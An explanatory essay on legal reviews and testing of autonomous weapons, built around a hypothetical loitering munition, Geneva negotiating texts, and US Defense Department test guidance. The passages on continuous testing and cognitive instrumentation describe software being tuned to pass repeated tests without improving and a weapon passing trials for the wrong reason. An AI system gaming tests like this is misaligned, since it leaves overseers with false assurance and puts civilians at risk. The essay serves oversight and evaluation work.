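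The words "substantial" and "material" can lead to different results. "Substantial" suggests a large change, while a change is material if it could affect the reviewer's conclusion, however small. A 1 percent change in battery life is neither, but a 1 percent change in how often the munition attacks ambulances is clearly material and arguably not substantial.

The Chair adopted "material", but the dispute continued on 3 September. The United States said it could not accept the clause at all. Russia called one of the paragraph's sub-paragraphs redundant and wanted it deleted. The United Kingdom found a drafting error in the clause, which had states review whether the modification itself complied with IHL. The relevant question is whether forces can still use the modified weapon lawfully, since a software patch cannot itself comply with IHL or violate it. Brazil recalled an earlier American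 proposal that would have required a review when a change affected the circumstances in which forces could lawfully use the weapon.

The final text omits the clause. Ukraine had argued that the clause did more than repeat the duty to review new weapons, because it covered changes to existing ones. Without it, a government can claim that an updated weapon isn't new and so needs no review. Under the ICRC's guide, states should review modified weapons too, but the guide is not binding.

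Three updates to the munition show how a ministry might handle the problem.

The first adds pickup trucks with mounted machine guns to the target list. Once the software has learned to recognise them, a programmer might need only an hour to make this change, but it requires a full review under either wording. A pickup, unlike a tank, is a lawful target only because of how someone is using it, and a water pump under a tarpaulin may look much like a covered gun. The ICRC considers general target profiles badly suited to such distinctions. The reviewer would have to reconsider whether the munition can distinguish between lawful and unlawful targets, and might well refuse approval.

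In another update, the supplier retrains the recognition software on thousands of new winter images without changing the target list or the code. The software now classifies 91 percent of vehicles correctly in snow, up from 68 percent, but in summer it mistakes 12 in every 1,000 harvesters for tanks, up from 5. With five harvesters in the square, the chance of at least one such mistake rises from about 2.5 to about 6 percent. The reviewer might have to extend the ban on use over farmland from harvest time to the whole growing season. That makes the change material, even though the supplier could truthfully say that the error rate has risen by less than one percentage point and is not substantial. The change would also meet the test in the American proposal, because the army could no longer lawfully use the munition in some places where it could before.

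The last update fixes a map that sometimes freezes on the operator's screen. It probably needs no legal review, only an engineer's note stating what has changed. The engineer still has to check the release, because if it also moves the stop button into a menu, operators may take four seconds longer to call off an attack, and someone in a harvester could die as a result. A clause limited to identifying, selecting and engaging targets might not cover this change. The British wording probably would, because a slower stop changes the weapon's anticipated effects.

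A ministry cannot use any of these wordings to tell which updates are material before testing them. The retrained software looked like an improvement until someone counted its wrong attacks on harvesters. A workable procedure would be to run the same fixed set of tests after every update and send the results to a lawyer whenever a figure crosses a limit set in the original review. The lawyer should compare each version with the one the reviewer approved, not with the previous update. Otherwise ten updates could each add one wrong attack per 1,000 harvesters, and the rate could rise from 5 to 15 without anyone noticing.

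### Sensors, networks and decision-support software

Sari warns that the Geneva definition could cover every sensor that might feed data to an autonomous weapon. Reviewers would then never finish, since almost any radar or camera might one day do so. It would be more practical to review each munition together with a list of the sensors that may guide it. If the army later wanted to add a coastal radar that can't tell a tank from a tractor, it would review the addition as a modification of the munition, without reviewing the radar's other uses.

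It is less clear whether states must review decision-support software. The ICRC leaves it out of its position paper on autonomous weapons, and Liivoja notes a growing academic literature on whether states need to review certain systems. The case against review is that the software does not carry out attacks and that a person is responsible for each decision. Armies also use thousands of programs that influence attacks in some way, including weather forecasts and spreadsheets, and a duty to review them all would overwhelm the few lawyers who do this work.

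Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons. If a headquarters used to build its target list from several weeks of observation and now takes the list from a program and gives an officer a minute to check each name, it has changed how it chooses whom to attack. That is a good reason to review software that proposes particular people or objects for attack, but not software that only supplies background information. The reviewer would have to examine both the program and how it is used, including how often it is wrong, how old its data may be, and whether an officer has enough time and independent information to reject its output. For a system like "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly locates people through their phones, the reviewer would also want to know who checks whether the target's family is at home.

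### Secret and self-judged

Critics doubt that national reviews can restrain anyone. The reviews are usually secret, and a ministry's own lawyers judge a weapon the ministry wants, applying their government's interpretation of the law. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* reports that some speakers at the 2019 talks considered Article 36 insufficient on its own and called for treaty negotiations. The campaign group Article 36 welcomes better reviews but argues that only an agreement between states can set clear boundaries for autonomous weapons.

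The argument about boundaries is convincing. Suppose two careful reviewers examine a version of the munition that attacks soldiers on foot. One shares the ICRC's doubts that such a weapon could spare the wounded and the surrendering, and rejects it. The other believes a commander can manage the risk by choosing the right place to use it, and approves it. Both have done what Article 36 requires. Better test data might not settle their disagreement, but a treaty banning the weapon would.

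There were also political reasons for distrust. Liivoja recalls that the governments most enthusiastic about legal reviews in the early talks were also firmly against any new binding rules, so reviews looked like an excuse to avoid a treaty. He thinks states don't have to choose between the two, because they would need reviews to apply a treaty. If states banned unpredictable autonomous weapons, for instance, somebody in each ministry would still have to decide whether a particular weapon was unpredictable. A treaty would therefore only partly solve the problem of states judging their own weapons, since reviewers would have a clearer rule but would still work for the ministry that wants the weapon.

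States defend the secrecy on national security and commercial grounds. Some of it is justified, since an enemy who learned that a munition performs badly in snow could plan to fight in winter. But an enemy would gain very little from knowing which office reviews weapons, what questions it asks, or how many weapons it has rejected or restricted over the past ten years. If a government withholds even this information, outsiders cannot tell whether it reviews weapons carefully or approves them automatically. The United Kingdom suggested that voluntary exchanges of review practice could build international confidence, and Australia has convened expert meetings for this purpose, most recently described in *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

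## Planning and running the tests

A legal reviewer can set sensible conditions on a weapon only if someone has measured how it behaves. In September 2025 the US Department of Defense published a long guide to such testing, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*. It is mainly for government teams doing developmental testing, which takes place while engineers can still change the design. Operational testing comes later and shows whether ordinary crews can carry out their missions with the system.

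The guidebook is advisory. It covers machines that act physically in the world but excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", although errors in these decision-support systems can also kill people.

According to the Department of Defense, autonomous systems are hard to test mainly because nobody controls them continuously, so they have to observe, interpret, decide and act across a wide range of conditions. Responsibility for safety shifts from the user towards the designers, developers and testers. Some components are also "black boxes", and nobody knows how they will perform in situations that have not been tested.

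### From training images to the front line

Testers start with the parts and work up to the whole system, because a fault is cheaper to fix in an image collection than in a finished aircraft. They check the images for wrong labels and for near-duplicates that appear in both the training and test sets, which would make the software look better than it is. Then they run the recognition program by itself on images it has not processed before. This takes minutes and exposes a bad program, but it doesn't test what the rest of the drone does after a correct recognition, such as whether it flies towards the right vehicle.

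Next, testers use the complete software to fly a simulated drone over a simulated landscape. They can repeat a scene, such as a bus parked beside a tank, 10,000 times from different angles without endangering anyone. But the simulation includes only the problems its programmers thought to add, so it may leave out something as ordinary as mud on the camera lens.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers put the real flight computer, camera and radio on a bench and feed them simulated signals. This exposes timing faults well. For example, if the recognition program takes 50 milliseconds per image on a developer's computer but 400 on the drone's small processor, a drone flying at 40 metres per second travels 14 metres further before it can react. Bench tests usually leave out vibration, heat and rain, so they may miss a loose connector.

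Live trials on a range test a system in real weather and flight, but they are expensive, so testers run few of them. Ranges also can't reproduce every condition the system will face in use. Safety rules keep people away from armed drones, so testers have to use mannequins, or actors with an unarmed drone, to learn how the system responds to civilians. Testers often can't jam satellite navigation freely either, because nearby airliners use it. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) wants American ranges to invest in places where several uncrewed systems can operate together safely, with reserved radio frequencies and instruments that record the effects on a mission.

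Testers can fill some of the gaps by mixing real and simulated elements, which the guidebook calls live, virtual and constructive testing. "Virtual" means real people operate simulated equipment, and "constructive" means the people are simulated too. For example, a real drone might fly over an empty range while its computer receives simulated images of a column of vehicles.

In operational trials, the soldiers who will use the weapon operate it against a unit playing the enemy, preferably while tired and with other work to do. These trials can reveal that crews set the search area incorrectly or hesitate to press the stop button. The trials are a poor guide to how the same crews will behave after the machine has been right every time for six months. The US Department of Defense concedes that its models and measures for teams of people and autonomous machines are not yet comprehensive or mature.

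Testing continues after the army accepts the weapon. Logs from operations are the only evidence from real combat, but they are incomplete, and they may reveal an error only after it has killed someone. A unit knows which vehicles its drones attacked, but it often doesn't know what was inside them and rarely learns about the tanks its drones flew past.

### When conditions differ from the training data

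Early results can be misleading, as a US Air Force experiment showed (Patrick Tucker, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Defense One, 2021). Developers had trained target-recognition software on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slanting angle. When they gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, the software was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, but its confidence scores still indicated about a 90 percent chance of being right.

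Only the viewpoint and the number of objects had changed, and a human analyst would have coped with that easily. Nothing had broken, and the missiles were of the kind the software was supposed to find. The confidence scores are more worrying, because they gave no warning that the software had met something unfamiliar. A drone that reported low confidence in that situation could hold its fire or call an operator. An operator who relied on this software's score would have had no reason to step in.

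Testers therefore have to vary conditions deliberately, including those nobody expects to matter. They can't vary everything, so the guidebook includes methods for choosing trials.

### Designed experiments

In a designed experiment, testers change several conditions at once according to a plan, so that they learn a lot from a few trials. If they instead started with a clear day and changed only one condition each time, they would test a clear night and a rainy day but miss a failure that occurs only on rainy nights.

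For the hypothetical munition, four conditions with three settings each give 81 combinations, which is too many to test in flight. The nine flights below include each pair of settings from two different conditions once.

| Flight | Light | Weather | Concealment | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | None | 500 m |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Netting | 1,000 m |
| 3 | Day | Snow | Trees | 1,500 m |
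| 4 | Dusk | Clear | Netting | 1,500 m |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | Trees | 500 m |
| 6 | Dusk | Snow | None | 1,000 m |
| 7 | Night | Clear | Trees | 1,000 m |
| 8 | Night | Rain | None | 1,500 m |
| 9 | Night | Snow | Netting | 500 m |

If flight 8 fails, the cause might be the night, the rain, the distance or some combination of them, and the testers need a few more flights to find out which. The plan can also miss a fault that appears only when three conditions combine. It tests every pairing of night, rain and netting, but never a tank under netting on a rainy night. A sensible team would run all 81 combinations many times in simulation, then fly the tests in the table and the combinations that looked worst in simulation. How many repetitions it needs is a separate, statistical question.

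The method also depends on listing the right conditions to test. The Air Force's developers could have run a well-designed experiment on light and weather and still missed the effect of camera angle.

### Runtime assurance

Testing can't rule out every fault in complex software, so engineers can add runtime assurance, which IEEE's draft guide P2817 also covers. A system with runtime assurance has three parts: the complex software, a much simpler monitoring program that checks a few measurable quantities, and a thoroughly tested backup action that the monitor triggers when the system approaches a limit. The US Air Force has used a similar system in F-16s since 2014, with a pilot in place of the complex software. A program predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and pulls it up if the pilot doesn't.

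For the munition, a monitor could enforce the edge of the search area. Suppose the drone flies at 40 metres per second, needs five seconds to turn round, and may be wrong about its position by 100 metres. The monitor must then start the turn 300 metres inside the boundary, which leaves about 19 of the 25 square kilometres to search. If jamming raises the possible position error to a kilometre, the monitor must start the turn 1,200 metres inside, and less than 7 square kilometres remain. The drone would stay inside the square, but a commander might dislike losing so much of the search area.

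The monitor is short enough for engineers to check line by line, which they can't usefully do with trained software. The supplier can also update the recognition program without repeating all the work on the boundary, provided the two programs are properly separated. The guidebook covers this separation in a section on "code isolation".

A monitor can check position, time and the number of attacks, but it can't check whether a vehicle is a tank, because a simple program that could do that reliably would make the complex one unnecessary. The monitor also needs its own source of information, because if both programs rely on the same satellite receiver, an enemy who feeds it a false position will mislead both. An armed drone has no perfectly safe backup action, since turning back, landing and self-destructing can each hurt someone, depending on what is below. Testers therefore need to try the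 backup action in every place where the monitor might trigger it.

### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, a team tries to make the system fail, as an enemy would. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) recounts one such trial, as told by an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect approaching people, using Marines who walked around in front of it. Then the Marines tried to reach it unnoticed, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

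The story is an anecdote, but it shows why tests need people with a reason to cheat. The software had learned what walking people look like, and six days of ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because everybody walked. Marines who want to win are better at finding such problems than the engineers who built the system, who tend to test the tricks they have already prepared for.

A search program can do part of this work automatically by making small changes to a simulated scene, such as to the sun angle or the netting, and moving towards the settings that make the recognition software least reliable. The guidebook includes such searches for outliers and boundaries. They find failures much faster than testing random scenes does, because most random scenes are easy.

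A successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness, but a failed one shows only that one team didn't find a way in the time it had. The enemy will have more time and will learn from each drone it shoots down.

### Continuous testing

The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended moving beyond the older approach, in which a ministry tested a design, approved it and bought it. It called for continuous threat assessment and continuous testing that extends into training and operations. For software, this means that every new version goes through automated tests, then simulation and then, if the changes warrant it, bench and range tests.

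DARPA has tried a fast version of this with the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI software can fly. The agency announced in 2024 that its team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, ending with mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A throughout and could take control. A small munition cannot carry a safety pilot, so runtime assurance has to provide some of that protection.

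Each time the software fails on certain images in a repeated test, the developers learn something about the test. After 20 rounds, they may have tuned the program to pass without making it any better in the field. An independent team should therefore keep some test material secret from the developers and regularly replace it with material from recent operations, so that the tests include the enemy's latest camouflage.

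### Cognitive instrumentation

Cognitive instrumentation records the software's internal steps in addition to the speed, position and commands that a flight recorder normally stores. These steps include which objects the software detected, how it classified them, what confidence it assigned and which actions it ranked below the one it took.

Testers need this record because a weapon can pass a test for the wrong reason. For example, the munition might find the right tank in every range trial, which would earn a perfect score if testers counted only hits. But the record might show that it settled on the target from too far away for the camera to resolve the tank's shape, and that it was responding to a patch of heat. This worked in the trials because the range staff had left the tanks' engines running and the trucks' engines off. In combat, the same software might steer the munition into a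 truck with a hot engine.

The record can come close to explaining the system's behaviour if the system uses hand-written rules. Much of a neural network's record is a long list of numbers, and the tools for working out which of them influenced the output can mislead. Recording also takes processor time and can change the behaviour that testers want to observe, so the recording instruments should stay in the fielded version, or testers should repeat some trials without them.

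### How to test a simulation

Most of the evidence on an autonomous weapon will come from simulation, so the simulation itself has to be checked. Engineers verify the simulation and then validate it, as they do the weapon. Validating a simulation means comparing its output with the real world. American practice adds accreditation, in which an official accepts the simulation for a stated use. The use matters because a simulation that predicts flight time very well may be useless for predicting what a camera detects in fog.

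The comparison works best when the engineers write down the simulation's predictions before the flight. Suppose it predicts that the munition will recognise a tank from 1,200 metres on a clear day and from 1,100 metres in rain. In live flights, the munition recognises the tank from 1,150 metres on a clear day but only 600 metres in rain. The simulation is acceptable for clear days, but it greatly underestimates the effect of rain. The engineers can adjust the simulated rain until the prediction is 600 metres, but they then need new flights in rain to check it, because they used the earlier ones to make the adjustment.

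Simulated tests can be misleading if the supplier trains the recognition software on images from the same simulator that the testers use. The simulated tanks all share small peculiarities, perhaps an edge that is slightly too sharp, and the software can learn to recognise those. It will then perform well in the simulated tests but badly outdoors. Testers should use a simulator built separately from the one used in training, and compare some of its results with live trials.

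Validating a simulation can take years. The United States needed a simulator to finish the operational tests of the F-35 fighter because it could not assemble enough modern air defences on one test range. Pilots flew the last 64 simulated missions in 2023, years later than planned, and DOT&E signed its report early in 2024. The office has since begun using training exercises and data from operational theatres to keep complex simulations valid. It wants operational testers involved early, so that engineers build the necessary recording instruments into each system.

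Simulations of enemy behaviour are the hardest to validate. Engineers can check simulated rain against measurements of real rain, but when they simulate an enemy's next decoy, they can only guess from the last one.

### The Geneva dispute over "realistic simulations"

Governments argued in Geneva over how realistic testing should be. Under the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, states were to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, partly through "testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to keep the July draft's duty to test in "realistic and variable" environments, because it considered such requirements essential to making human control meaningful. By 2 September, the wording before the delegates no longer included either adjective.

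According to the United Nations transcript, Australia asked for the word "realistic" to be restored, arguing that realistic simulations create confidence in a system and inform the judgement needed to use it lawfully. Mexico also preferred "realistic" but could accept the ICRC's alternative, "representative". Ukraine called evaluation based on realistic simulations pivotal to reviewing any military AI. It took the most demanding position, saying that a simulation must reproduce the actual circumstances of use because the human control a weapon needs depends on them.

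The United Kingdom wanted states to use simulations only "when necessary". Its delegate said states might not always need one if they could establish a weapon's expected performance by other appropriate means. That is reasonable for a ship's gun that testers can fire at real target drones over the sea, but much less convincing for a weapon that has to tell tanks from harvesters in a populated area, where live trials can cover only a few situations. The British wording also lets each state decide when simulation is necessary. Spain wanted to shorten the sentence to "conducting testing and evaluation", which a single test flight in good weather might satisfy.

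Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, probably made the best suggestion. It wanted the text to state the aim first, assessing performance in "representative and anticipated operational environments", and then to mention simulation as one method. Testers could apply this wording because it requires them to compare the test conditions with the planned use, without tying them to a technique. The university also warned that without the word "variable", the text would allow tests in a narrow range of environments unlike those where forces would use the weapon.

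Stop Killer Robots had raised a more basic objection six months earlier in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group on 4 March. The campaign argued that realistic simulations can indicate behaviour only for simpler, deterministic systems, which always respond to the same input in the same way. It said more complex systems "could not reliably be tested in this way".

The objection is half right. Knowing that a weapon responds predictably to identical inputs doesn't help much if it never meets the same input twice, and no simulation can cover every street and every kind of camouflage. A complex system that passes a million simulated missions may still fail on the first real one. But simulation remains one of the best ways to find faults, because a single failure in a realistic scene is enough to show that a fault exists. Without it, testers would have only a few dozen live trials, which cover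 even less. If Stop Killer Robots is right that simulation can't establish how a certain weapon will behave, no other test is likely to do so either. The army then has to narrow the weapon's task until tests can cover it, or do without the weapon. The campaign would largely accept that conclusion, since it believes that many such systems could never be under meaningful human control.

The aim of the testing changed too. According to the United Nations, the Chair told delegates on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised draft asked states to ensure only that a weapon's capabilities and limitations "can be understood". A ministry could meet this requirement with a clear test report that commanders never read. The same draft dropped explainability, which Chile and Stop Killer Robots regretted, and later changes removed predictability, reliability and traceability.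 Human Rights Watch noted that the adopted text also lost its references to design and development. Most testing takes place during those stages.

Some delegations had objected that these terms do not correspond to duties in existing law. Utrecht answered that predictability is an unstated condition of several rules, including proportionality and precautions. If that is right, an army needs the test evidence whether or not the Geneva text mentions it.

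### Who tests the tester?

The supplier and the officer in charge of buying the weapon both run useful tests, but neither gains much from a trial that might stop the programme, because the supplier wants to sell the weapon and the officer wants to deliver it on time. The guidebook is therefore written mainly for independent government teams. Even a formally independent team will mostly repeat the supplier's results if it has to use the supplier's simulator, images and definition of failure.

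The United States has an unusually strong office for overseeing operational tests. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after complaints that the armed services were testing their own weapons too leniently. The services still run most operational tests, but DOT&E approves the test plans for major programmes and reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. In September 2024 it was overseeing 265 systems, according to its *Executive Summary*. Over the preceding year it had approved 24 test strategies and master plans, rejected one, and published 47 reports.

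In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. It had employed 94 people, according to James O'Donnell's *The Pentagon is gutting the team that tests AI and weapons systems* (MIT Technology Review, 2025). Hegseth justified the cut in a memo, citing redundant work and savings of more than $300 million a year. If the office still had 265 systems to oversee, the cut would leave almost six per staff member, up from about three, not counting the lost contractors.

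The office lost half its staff as trained software was making testing harder. A specialist who can tell whether a supplier's test images overlap with its training images is difficult to replace, and the guidebook lists personnel among the main challenges of testing autonomy. The office also has less capacity to check the evidence behind the summaries that the services send it. Some of its earlier work may well have been redundant, however, and slow testing delays equipment that soldiers are waiting for.

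DOT&E still operates, and its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still describes its mission as rigorous and independent evaluation. Carroll Quade signed the report in March 2026 as an official performing the director's duties. The president normally nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice. A temporary head is in a weaker position to tell a general that a weapon doesn't work.

Testers also need to be involved early, because the contract determines what they can access. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the Pentagon should update its testing policies. It recommended that developmental and operational testers have a say in acquisition strategies, including on access to "digital twins", which are detailed computer models of a particular system that engineers keep updated to match the real one. The Pentagon agreed, but GAO still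 listed the recommendation as open in March 2026. If the contract gives the government no right to use the twin or inspect the software, its testers may need the supplier's permission to look for faults.

Testing is even harder for countries that buy autonomous weapons abroad. Few of them have suitable ranges or simulators, and an exporter's tests reflect the exporter's terrain and enemies. A buyer can at least insist on the raw results as well as the summary, and run its own trials in local weather and with local farm vehicles.

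## Judging whether the test results are good enough

After testing, an official has to decide whether the weapon passes. Part of the decision is statistical, because a few hundred trials provide only limited evidence about errors that should be very rare. The official also has to decide which errors matter most and how many are tolerable.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose the hypothetical munition meets 299 civilian vehicles, one per trial, and attacks none of them. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because a munition that attacks one civilian vehicle in 10,000 would make no errors in the same test 97 percent of the time. But the testers can work out the highest error rate that is reasonably consistent with their results.

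If the munition fails independently with probability p in each trial, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
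|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | Just below 1% |
| 2,995 | Just below 0.1% |
| 29,956 | Just below 0.01% |

Demonstrating an error rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. An army might manage 299 flights of a cheap drone, but few armies could manage 2,995, each past a different vehicle.

Developers of driverless cars have the same problem. The American traffic death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night, about 12 and a half years.

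The 95 percent describes the test, not the probability that the weapon is safe. A munition that fails in exactly 1 percent of trials would complete 299 trials without a failure just under 5 percent of the time. If its supplier could restart the test after each failure and report only the clean run, the munition would have a 64 percent chance of passing within 20 attempts. Testers therefore have to report every run.

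The test can also reject good weapons. A munition with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the maximum allowed, would still have about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. A ministry that wants 99 percent confidence needs 459 trials without a failure, and would reject good weapons even more often.

### One failure, similar trials and new software

If the munition makes one wrong attack in 299 trials, the upper bound rises from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. With one failure, the team needs 473 trials to support "below 1 percent", and with two it needs 628.

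The team should choose the number of trials before it starts. Suppose it plans 299 trials and adds another 174 only if exactly one goes wrong. A munition with a true failure rate of 1 percent then gets a second chance, which raises its probability of passing from about 5 to 7.6 percent. The team should also decide beforehand which trials it may discard, such as those with a badly fitted camera. After a wrong attack, people who want the weapon to pass will find many reasons to exclude that flight.

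The formula assumes independent trials, which is often the weakest part of the claim. Suppose a team flies past ten vehicles 30 times each on the same afternoon and records 300 successes. If the software always gives the same answer for the same vehicle, the team has run only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is 26 percent. Usually, results for the same vehicle are only partly correlated. A common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each batch and ρ is the correlation between results within a batch. With batches of 30 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the bound is 3.8 percent. A team with no failures can't estimate that correlation from its pass results, so it has to use other evidence, such as failures of earlier versions.

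The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. If 30 of the 299 trials took place in snow, they support only an upper bound of 9.5 percent on the failure rate in snow. Adversarial tests and designed experiments deliberately include a larger share of hard cases than everyday use would, which helps find faults but distorts an estimate of the everyday failure rate. To estimate that rate, the team needs a separate set of trials picked at random from the conditions of intended use.

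After a software update, the existing test evidence comes from a version the army no longer uses. Most of it may still apply if engineers have changed only a well-separated part, such as the map display. If they have retrained the recognition software, the count of test flights has to start again. An army that can make 299 test flights a year and receives an update every month has about 25 flights for each version, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 12 percent.

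Regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change, helps if the team has kept recordings of civilian vehicles that the developers have never seen. The new software can process all 2,995 recordings in minutes, though this tests only recognition. Simulation is even faster. A million simulated missions without a failure support a failure rate below 0.0003 percent, but only inside the simulator, so any difference between the simulator and the real world probably matters far more than the sampling error.

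The testing guidebook published by the Department of Defense in 2025 describes how testers can use results from successive versions to predict when a system will be good enough. They plot measures such as major failures, loss of control and incorrect decisions over time and fit a growth curve, as engineers have long done for hardware. If successive versions make 40, 20 and 10 wrong attacks per 1,000 trials, the next might make five. The guidebook warns that an unsuitable model gives unreliable results and that most models do not account for changes in the environment. Growth curves are useful for planning, but a version that has made ten wrong attacks should not pass because the next is forecast to make five.

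### Why most alerts can be wrong in the field

A weapon can do well in a fair test and still be wrong about most of the vehicles it flags as targets in use. Suppose a recognition program finds 95 percent of targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian vehicles. The testers try it on 500 targets and 500 civilian vehicles, but the army then uses it on roads where only ten vehicles in every 1,000 are targets. On those roads it would flag about 29 vehicles in every 1,000, and about 20 of them would be civilian.

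| | Test set | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Targets among 1,000 vehicles | 500 | 10 |
| Targets it flags | 475 | 9.5 |
| Civilian vehicles it flags | 10 | 19.8 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 98% | 32% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 96.5% | 98% |

The program has the same error rates on the road as in the test, but most of its alerts there are false because it meets 99 civilian vehicles for every target. Among 10,000 vehicles, it would on average flag 95 of the 100 targets and 198 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles. In general, if r is the share of targets it finds, f the share of civilian vehicles it flags and b the share of vehicles that are targets, the share of alerts that are right is rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

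The overall accuracy in the bottom row is misleading, because it rises from 96.5 to 98 percent as the alerts become less trustworthy. A program that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate on the road.

If the errors were independent, a munition with two warheads that attacked the first two vehicles it flagged would have about a 90 percent chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle. For 95 percent of alerts on this road to be right, the program could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 2,000. Under the zero-failure rule, a test to show that error rate would need about 5,900 different civilian vehicles and no false alerts.

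The army could also use the munition only where targets are common. Against an armoured column in a desert that civilians have left, the munition might even perform better than it did on the half-and-half test set. Testers therefore have to report the assumed mix of traffic with the result, and the operating envelope should include that mix.

### What to count, and who suffers from the errors

Testers usually call the share of targets found "recall" and the share of alerts that are correct "precision". They need both measures. They also need the rate of false alerts for each kind of civilian vehicle, because precision changes with the number and kinds of vehicles present.

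They also have to decide what counts as one opportunity for error. A 2 percent error rate per vehicle is very different from 2 percent per image. If the software examined each civilian vehicle in 20 images, with a 2 percent chance of an independent error in each, it would wrongly flag about a third of the vehicles at least once. Successive images are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower, but a supplier who quotes the rate per image still makes the product look much safer than it is. For a commander, the most useful figure is probably the number of wrong attacks per mission in a described area.

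The two kinds of error harm different people. If the munition misses a tank, the tank may go on to kill soldiers or the civilians they are defending, whereas if it attacks a bus, the passengers die. A single score that gives both errors equal weight does not show this difference.

The pass mark divides the risks in a similar way. Passing too many bad weapons endangers civilians, who have no part in designing the test, while failing too many good ones costs the supplier money and leaves soldiers waiting for equipment. Suppliers and soldiers can complain to the ministry much more easily than civilians can. Whoever sets the pass mark will therefore hear more about good weapons that fail than about bad ones that pass, which is a reason to set it before anyone knows the results.

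The guidebook offers task-based certification as an alternative to a single pass or fail. Testers judge whether a system can perform a particular mission task in its intended environment, and officials can certify it for limited operations first. They might approve the munition for attacks on tanks in empty desert but not near villages. Limiting certification in this way makes statistical sense because evidence from one mix of conditions supports only a claim about that mix.

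The method also shifts attention from individual requirements to the whole mission, which is riskier. A munition that destroyed its two tanks in 98 missions out of 100 and attacked an ambulance in the other two would look excellent if judged on mission success. The Department of Defense lists safety among the measures for each task, but also acknowledges that judging complex tasks can be subjective. A ministry would do better to keep separate limits on the worst errors and apply them however high the mission success rate is.

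### Better than a person, or better than what?

A pass mark can be based on human performance, an existing weapon's performance or a fixed figure. The guidebook recommends human performance as the baseline where suitable standards exist, and says autonomous systems should meet or exceed it. This is appealing because people misidentify targets too, especially when tired or under fire, and refusing a weapon that makes fewer mistakes could cost lives.

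A fair comparison between people and the machine is hard to arrange because both need the same vehicles, the same sensors and realistic time to decide. The result also depends on which people the testers recruit, since a tired crew at night is easier to beat than a specialist at a desk. The Department of Defense concedes that human standards may not exist for a task or may not be relevant to an autonomous system, and that some need subjective interpretation. It was still developing tools for this method in 2025.

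The comparison also takes a lot of trials. Suppose crews wrongly identify 1 percent of civilian vehicles as targets and the software 0.5 percent. Testers would need about 4,700 independent trials each for the crews and the software to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

Even then, a lower error rate doesn't guarantee less harm. If the crews judge 1,000 civilian vehicles a month, they misidentify ten. If cheap drones let the army search far more widely and the software judges 10,000, it misidentifies 50. Software errors may also be more alike. Crews don't usually share each other's mistakes, but every copy of a program may misidentify the same tractor.

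An existing weapon is often a more relevant comparison, because it is what the army would use instead. If the alternative to the munition is an artillery barrage over the whole square, an imperfect munition may spare many civilians. The comparison also matters legally, because armies have a duty to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. But the supplier can choose a comparison that makes its weapon look good, and an attack that does less harm than an unlawful barrage can still be unlawful.

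A fixed figure avoids arguments over what to compare the munition with, and doesn't become easier to meet when crews are poorly trained. But somebody has to justify the number. A sensible ministry would probably set a fixed limit on attacks against protected people and objects, then check whether the munition also does better than the crews and weapons already available. A munition that exceeds the limit should fail even if it does better than they do.

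### The Geneva argument over "adequately"

In the July 2026 draft from the Geneva talks, states were to ensure that an autonomous weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets were "adequately predictable and reliable". The ICRC saw this requirement and the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as a way to put into practice the prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

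By 2 September, the text no longer qualified the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable. Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently", according to the United Nations transcript, and Singapore noted that several delegations still had questions about how much predictability and reliability the text required. The United Kingdom asked for "sufficiently predictable" and said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" were common technical terms with no distinct legal meaning. Ukraine thought the requirement was common sense, since any responsible user would want a predictable and reliable weapon.

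The next day's draft restored "adequately", but only before "reliable". "Predictable", now in another part of the sentence, had no qualifier. Turkey objected that absolute predictability was not a realistic technical standard for learning systems, and that nobody could guarantee it for any complex system, including a human operator. It suggested adding "adequately", "reasonably", "sufficiently" or "to the extent feasible".

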